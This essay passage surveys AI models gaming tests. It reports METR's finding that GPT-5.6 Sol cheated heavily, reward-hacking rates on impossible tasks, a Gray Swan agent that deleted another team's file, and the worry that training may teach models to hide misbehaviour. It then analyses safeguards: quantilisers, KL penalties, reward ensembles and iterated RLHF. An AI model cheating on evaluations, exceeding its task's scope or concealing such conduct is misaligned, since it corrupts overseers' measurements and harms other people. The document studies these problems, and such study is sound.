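METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate the model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a flaw in the test or used a strategy that the task ruled out. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated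 more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The estimates differ so much because they depend heavily on a few long tasks. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of these tasks. It considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model's real abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

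METR published this under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. It said the review was about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and it advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Developers measure such behaviour too, and report it in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. In one kind of test the task has no honest solution, so a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, gives the following rates:

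| Impossible tasks | Instructions | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | Told not to cheat | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen | No warning | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Told not to cheat | 3.8% | 31.6% |

Telling a model not to cheat reduced cheating in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the older model cheated more often on the screen tasks after the warning, though this may be chance.

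In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched a comparison of models from many developers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the tests 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and says that Gray Swan funds its own public assessments. The 4.1% doesn't show that Anthropic's models improved after the spring, because Anthropic's earlier tests used different scenarios, deliberately chosen to invite cheating.

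A low rate of observed misbehaviour can also mean that a model has become better at hiding it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since training might have taught them to avoid detection. If developers train models to lower these rates, the rates also become optimisation targets.

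### Which cases involve extremes

| Case | Kind of failure | Evidence of a parameter near a limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Agreement pushed too far | None published |
| Twitter's ranking | Engagement pushed too far, which brought anger with it | Measured, and well short of a limit |
| Best of many private versions | Partly luck, partly fitting voters' tastes | None |
| Training on Arena data | Unclear: voters' tastes, repeated questions or both | None |
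| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Loophole | None |
| Impossible tasks | Loophole | None |

The GPT-4o update is hard to classify. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may exploit quirks in the people who rate them to look better without being better, which would make flattery a loophole in human judgement. But the update also fits the pattern of a quality pushed too far, because a model that agreed somewhat less would have been fine, and OpenAI solved the immediate problem by going back to one that did.

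Gray Swan's scenarios don't all fall into one class either. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent was doing its task rather than avoiding it, but it pursued the one quantity it had been given and sacrificed something its instructions had left out, much as the all-armour ship gives up endurance.

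The loophole cases give little support to the claim that optimisation pushes designs to extreme values, because cheating on a test is not the highest or lowest setting of any obvious parameter. Like EURISKO's crew of 101, it works because of a particular feature of the rules. The cases do support the separate claim that a design chosen for its score can be worse than the score indicates, since the score is certainly wrong when a model passes an impossible task.

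Cheating can be called extreme in the broader sense of extremal Goodhart, because ordinary attempts at a task don't involve it. Some loopholes also lie next to a limit, as they did for the simulated robots with only a few cells. But if every unusual way of scoring well counts as extreme, no result could count against the claim that optimisation pushes designs to extremes. The narrower meaning also matters in practice. A cap on agreeableness might have prevented much of the trouble with GPT-4o, but capping the length or tone of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would not have given METR a usable measurement.

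The 2026 figures don't show whether more optimisation leads to more cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than the earlier models METR had tested, but Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Besides the amount of optimisation, these models differ in their training data, their reward signals and how hard their developers worked to prevent cheating. To isolate the effect of optimisation, a developer would have to publish cheating rates for successive versions of one model during a single training run with an unchanged reward.

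## Methods that stop the search short of the extreme

Developers who can't perfect a score can still limit how far a search optimises it. Stopping early is the simplest way, but it requires some idea of how wrong the score is. Other methods change the search's rules, how it chooses, or the score itself.

### Changing the rules

A rule against one bad extreme design can lead the search to another. Suppose a ship's ten units now have to cover armour (a), endurance (e) and repair equipment (r). The score is a + 0.5e + 0.4r, and the true goal is a × e × r. The best-scoring ship puts all ten units into armour, so its true value is 0. If the designers cap armour at 4, the search puts the other six units into endurance, because each unit adds more to the score there than in repair equipment. The new ship still has no repair equipment, so its true value is still 0. If the designers add a second rule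 requiring at least 3 units of repair equipment, the search produces a ship with 4 units of armour, 3 of endurance and 3 of repair equipment. Its true value is 36, the highest possible in whole units.

A linear constraint cuts off part of the design space and creates new corners along the cut. A linear score still has its maximum at a corner, so the best design moves to a different corner, much as EURISKO's designs did after the 1982 rule changes.

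Rules are harder to enforce when nobody can measure the requirement directly. Chatbot developers often use a learned safety model to reject unsafe answers and a reward model to choose among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this arrangement for best-of-n sampling. The paper calls it *safety hacking* when the chosen answer passes the learned check but is unsafe.

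Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are unsafe, pass the check and have a higher reward than any safe answer. The system returns an unsafe answer whenever the batch contains one of these, which happens about 63% of the time with 100 answers and 99% with 500. If the percentage is smaller, it takes a larger batch to reach the same risk. Wachi and colleagues prove that the average errors of both models can be arbitrarily small while a large enough batch still makes safety hacking almost certain. The safety model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe the system will be with larger batches. In their experiments, safety hacking increased with the number of answers mainly because unsafe answers that had passed the check became more likely to outrank every safe one.

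### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of restraint in a 2016 paper. A *quantiliser* chooses at random among good options instead of taking the best one. It works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. For example, this could be how likely a person would be to take that action.
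2. Rank the actions by score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The last step divides the probability of each action it keeps by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then

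expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.1, expected harm can rise at most tenfold. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, adds that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that keep harm within this bound.

Suppose one design in 1,000 is disastrous and has the highest score. A maximiser always picks it. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 10% of designs, so it picks the disastrous one 1% of the time. Best-of-n sampling limits this risk in a similar way, because drawing n designs makes any given design at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

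| q | Quantiliser picks the disaster | Best of 1/q draws picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 63% |

One objection to quantilising is that someone has to supply the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, which is very likely safe, but also asks where trusted distributions come from. In the ten-unit ship example, the result depends heavily on the distribution. If every split of the units is equally likely, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks ships with 9 to 10 units of armour. Their average true value is 4.7, compared with 16.7 for a ship chosen at random. If the distribution instead covers only the ships experienced designers build, which have 3 to 6 units of armour, the quantiliser's average is 24.3, slightly better than the designers'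 own 24.

Even a trustworthy distribution becomes risky with repeated use. If the quantiliser in the table makes 100 separate choices with q = 0.1, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, compared with about 10% for the trusted distribution. The risk can increase more if harm comes from a combination of choices. Each choice can make its part ten times as likely, so two choices can make the whole combination 100 times as likely, and ten choices 10 billion times.

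MIRI mentions another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions already have very good or very bad consequences. If an ordinary action does 100 units of expected harm and 101 of expected good, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could raise the expected harm to 1,000 without a matching rise in the good.

A quantiliser also needs a suitable q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the score and an unmeasured part. If the score never understates true performance, and overstates it by at most k on average in the trusted distribution, then a quantiliser's average true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose scores in the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and k is 0.05. The guaranteed minimum is 9 when q is 0.1, but only 4.95 when q is 0.01. It is also 4.95 when q is 1, which means sampling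 from the whole trusted distribution. If k were 5 or more, q = 1 would give the best guarantee.

These results depend on the score never understating performance. Carey proves that if the score can understate performance without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, either copying or maximising has the best guarantee. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only copying has any guarantee.

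Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks. Each quantiliser learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of people's recorded attempts.

| Task | Proxy | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forwards | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
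| Play pinball without a known trick | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so it didn't predict where the method would help most. One reason may be that these quantilisers learned from a limited number of recordings and could only approximate the top fraction.

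The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether quantilising is worth the trouble for AI systems that already generate human-like outputs. It argues that a quantiliser is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since finding one output in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

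### KL penalties

Developers of language models more often use a *KL penalty*, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. For a single question, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

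Without the second term, this is a linear function of the probabilities, so the corner theorem implies that a best model always gives a highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) calls this "distribution collapse".

To find the solution with the penalty, define

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

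β log Z − β × (KL divergence of p from p\*).

The first term is the same for every p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best possible model. Korbak and Perez interpret p\* as the result of a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

If two answers are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 1, the better-scored one ends up with a probability of 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.2. As β shrinks, the solution approaches the corner, where this probability would be 100%, but never reaches it for any β above zero.

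A KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become, whereas a quantiliser limits the increase to a factor of 1/q. Suppose again that one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, and that its reward is 1 higher than every other answer's. With β = 0.2, its probability rises from 0.1% to about 13%. If its reward is 2 higher, its probability rises to about 96%. A large enough error in the reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, which is why heavy-tailed errors are so dangerous for this method.

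Wachi and colleagues derive a firmer limit using a different measure, chi-squared divergence. They show that if the final choice stays within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the answers that pass the safety check, the risk of safety hacking has an upper bound, however many answers the system draws. If 1% of the passing answers are unsafe and the divergence is 1, at most about 11% of the chosen answers are unsafe. But this restraint can't remove unsafe answers that have already passed the check. For some reward models, the restrained method they studied is no safer than taking the highest-scoring answer.

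The penalty also depends on the starting model being safe to stay close to. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty is unreliable for advanced systems if the starting model merely predicts what a trusted person would do. One reason is that a predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to things the person would never do. If it assigns a bad action a probability of one in 1,000, taking that action every time produces a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly the way their theory describes, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice.

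A starting model that is too narrow causes the opposite problem, because the penalty can then block small improvements as well as extreme changes. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined programs that learn continuous movements, starting from a policy fitted to an expert's behaviour. When this policy allowed very little variation around its average movement, the penalty became very large and learning slowed or stopped. For example, if two normal distributions have the same variance and their averages are 0.1 apart, the KL divergence between them is 0.5 when the variance is 0.01, but 5 when the variance is 0.001.

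### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an answer can't win just because one model scores it too highly. Suppose three models give one answer 9, 2 and 3 and another answer 4, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average, but the second wins under worst-case optimisation, a more cautious rule that uses only each answer's lowest score.

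Averaging works well only if the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J models:

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J),

where σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the average correlation between errors. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6 and a hundred reduce it to 0.505. Even a hundred such models are worth less than two independent ones.

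They then bound how much the winning answer's score overstates its quality. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the models are not consistently too generous on that question, the average overstatement for the best of K answers is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the average error. (For errors that aren't normally distributed, v is a somewhat different measure of their spread.)

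| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Maximum average overstatement, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, which developers sometimes treat as a warning sign, shows only the errors that the models do not share. If every model overrates long answers by 2 points, they can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, the ensemble's own scores can never reveal a shared error, so developers need an outside check. If that check is noisy, its errors look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Comparing the ensemble with two independent checks, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge, removes this distortion.

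Experiments on combining reward models have also given mixed results. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, averaged reward models from successive rounds of training and found no significant gain over using the latest one alone. They note that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also found little benefit from simple averaging. Using larger reward models, with 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, made both averaging and worst-case optimisation considerably more effective.

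The main drawback of an ensemble is that every model must score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less computation, such as putting several small scoring layers on one shared model or averaging several models' parameters into a single model. Sharing a base model may make an ensemble's errors more correlated, which would reduce its advantage.

### Constrained training

*Constrained training* sets a ceiling on the reward, whereas a KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version based on work by Moskovitz and colleagues from 2023. Developers first train a language model without any restraint, recording both the reward and a trusted measure of quality. They repeat this several times and note the reward at which quality starts to fall in each run.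 If quality peaked at rewards of 6.1, 6.4 and 5.8, they would take the lowest, 5.8, as the ceiling. They then train a new model only until it reaches the ceiling.

For the ten-unit ship with armour as its score, the ceiling would be 5, which gives the best ship. However, this method needs several complete runs that go too far and a good measure of the true goal. A developer with such a measure could also stop training when quality peaks. The ceiling is more useful if it still works for later runs where nobody measures quality, but a different training method might reach the same reward with worse answers.

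Other constraints apply to individual answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) subtracts a fixed penalty from an answer's score when a learned cost model rates the answer as too harmful. When the system chose the best of 10 answers by this score, over 90% of its responses were safe, compared with 60% for an earlier method, Safe RLHF. The paper warns that drawing more answers may stop helping if the reward and cost models contain errors, the situation Wachi and colleagues analyse.

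A high average reward can hide rare disasters. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets developers set requirements for any part of the reward distribution. For example, a developer could require the worst 1% of answers to improve even if the average stays the same. This helps with rare bad answers that the reward model correctly scores low, but not with disasters that it scores highly.

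### Updating the score during the search

Averaging several reward models can make a score more accurate, but it can't remove the errors they share. Wolf and colleagues tested a way to keep correcting the score as training proceeds, called *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Like the molecule search that retrained its predictor on new simulations, it collects fresh data as the search moves into unfamiliar territory. Each round had three steps:

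1. The current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model chose the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices.
3. They trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. After four rounds, every version that reset the language model to its original state before each round still had a positive gold score at high divergence. The best version trained each reward model on the data from all rounds so far. By the fourth round it had four times as much data as in the first, which probably explains part of its advantage. But a version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse. Since it had no more data than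 the first-round reward model, the improvement must have come from using fresh data.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth. All the models were small, and the gold model again stood in for human raters. With real raters, every round would require new ratings, and errors that the raters share would remain.

Results also depended on which language model each round started from. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, but it discarded any useful progress from earlier rounds. When they started from a blend of earlier models, scores rose steadily but did not match those from restarting within four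 rounds.

Engineers also use conservative objective models and scores that cover many operating conditions to try to correct the score before the search begins. This works only for weaknesses that the designers can anticipate. Updating the score can deal with unexpected failures if raters notice them. *Embedded Agency* argues that failures caused by an adversary are especially hard to observe at low levels of optimisation, so early rounds may give no warning of them.

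### The price of restraint

Engineers measure a safety margin from the point at which something fails, so when a design is nearly extreme only because that scores best, its distance from the end of the allowed range is not a safety margin. The ship with 9 units of armour and 1 of endurance, which scored best because of the endurance bonus, is one unit short of the armour limit but four units past the point where more armour makes it worse.

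A KL penalty holds a search back, but the distance it leaves isn't necessarily a safety margin. If a new reward model gave every answer five times the reward, a β of 1 would let the better-scored answer's probability rise to 99.3% instead of 73%, even though the answers' real quality would be the same. The margin is useful only if β is chosen using evidence about the score's errors.

Stopping short of the extreme gives a worse result when the extreme really is best. For the floating battery, where armour is the true goal, a maximiser gets 10 units. If every split is equally likely, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 averages 9.5 and one with q = 0.5 averages 7.5. Similarly, *PIRA* (2025) argues that limits on divergence often prevent a language model from learning all it could.

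The loss is much greater when good designs are rare. The six-legged robot's elbow-walking gait was unlike any its designers had thought possible, so a distribution based on their expectations would have given it almost no probability. Suppose the highest-scoring design in 1,000 is a breakthrough instead of a disaster. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 still picks it only 1% of the time, because its limit depends on how rare a design is, not on whether it is good.
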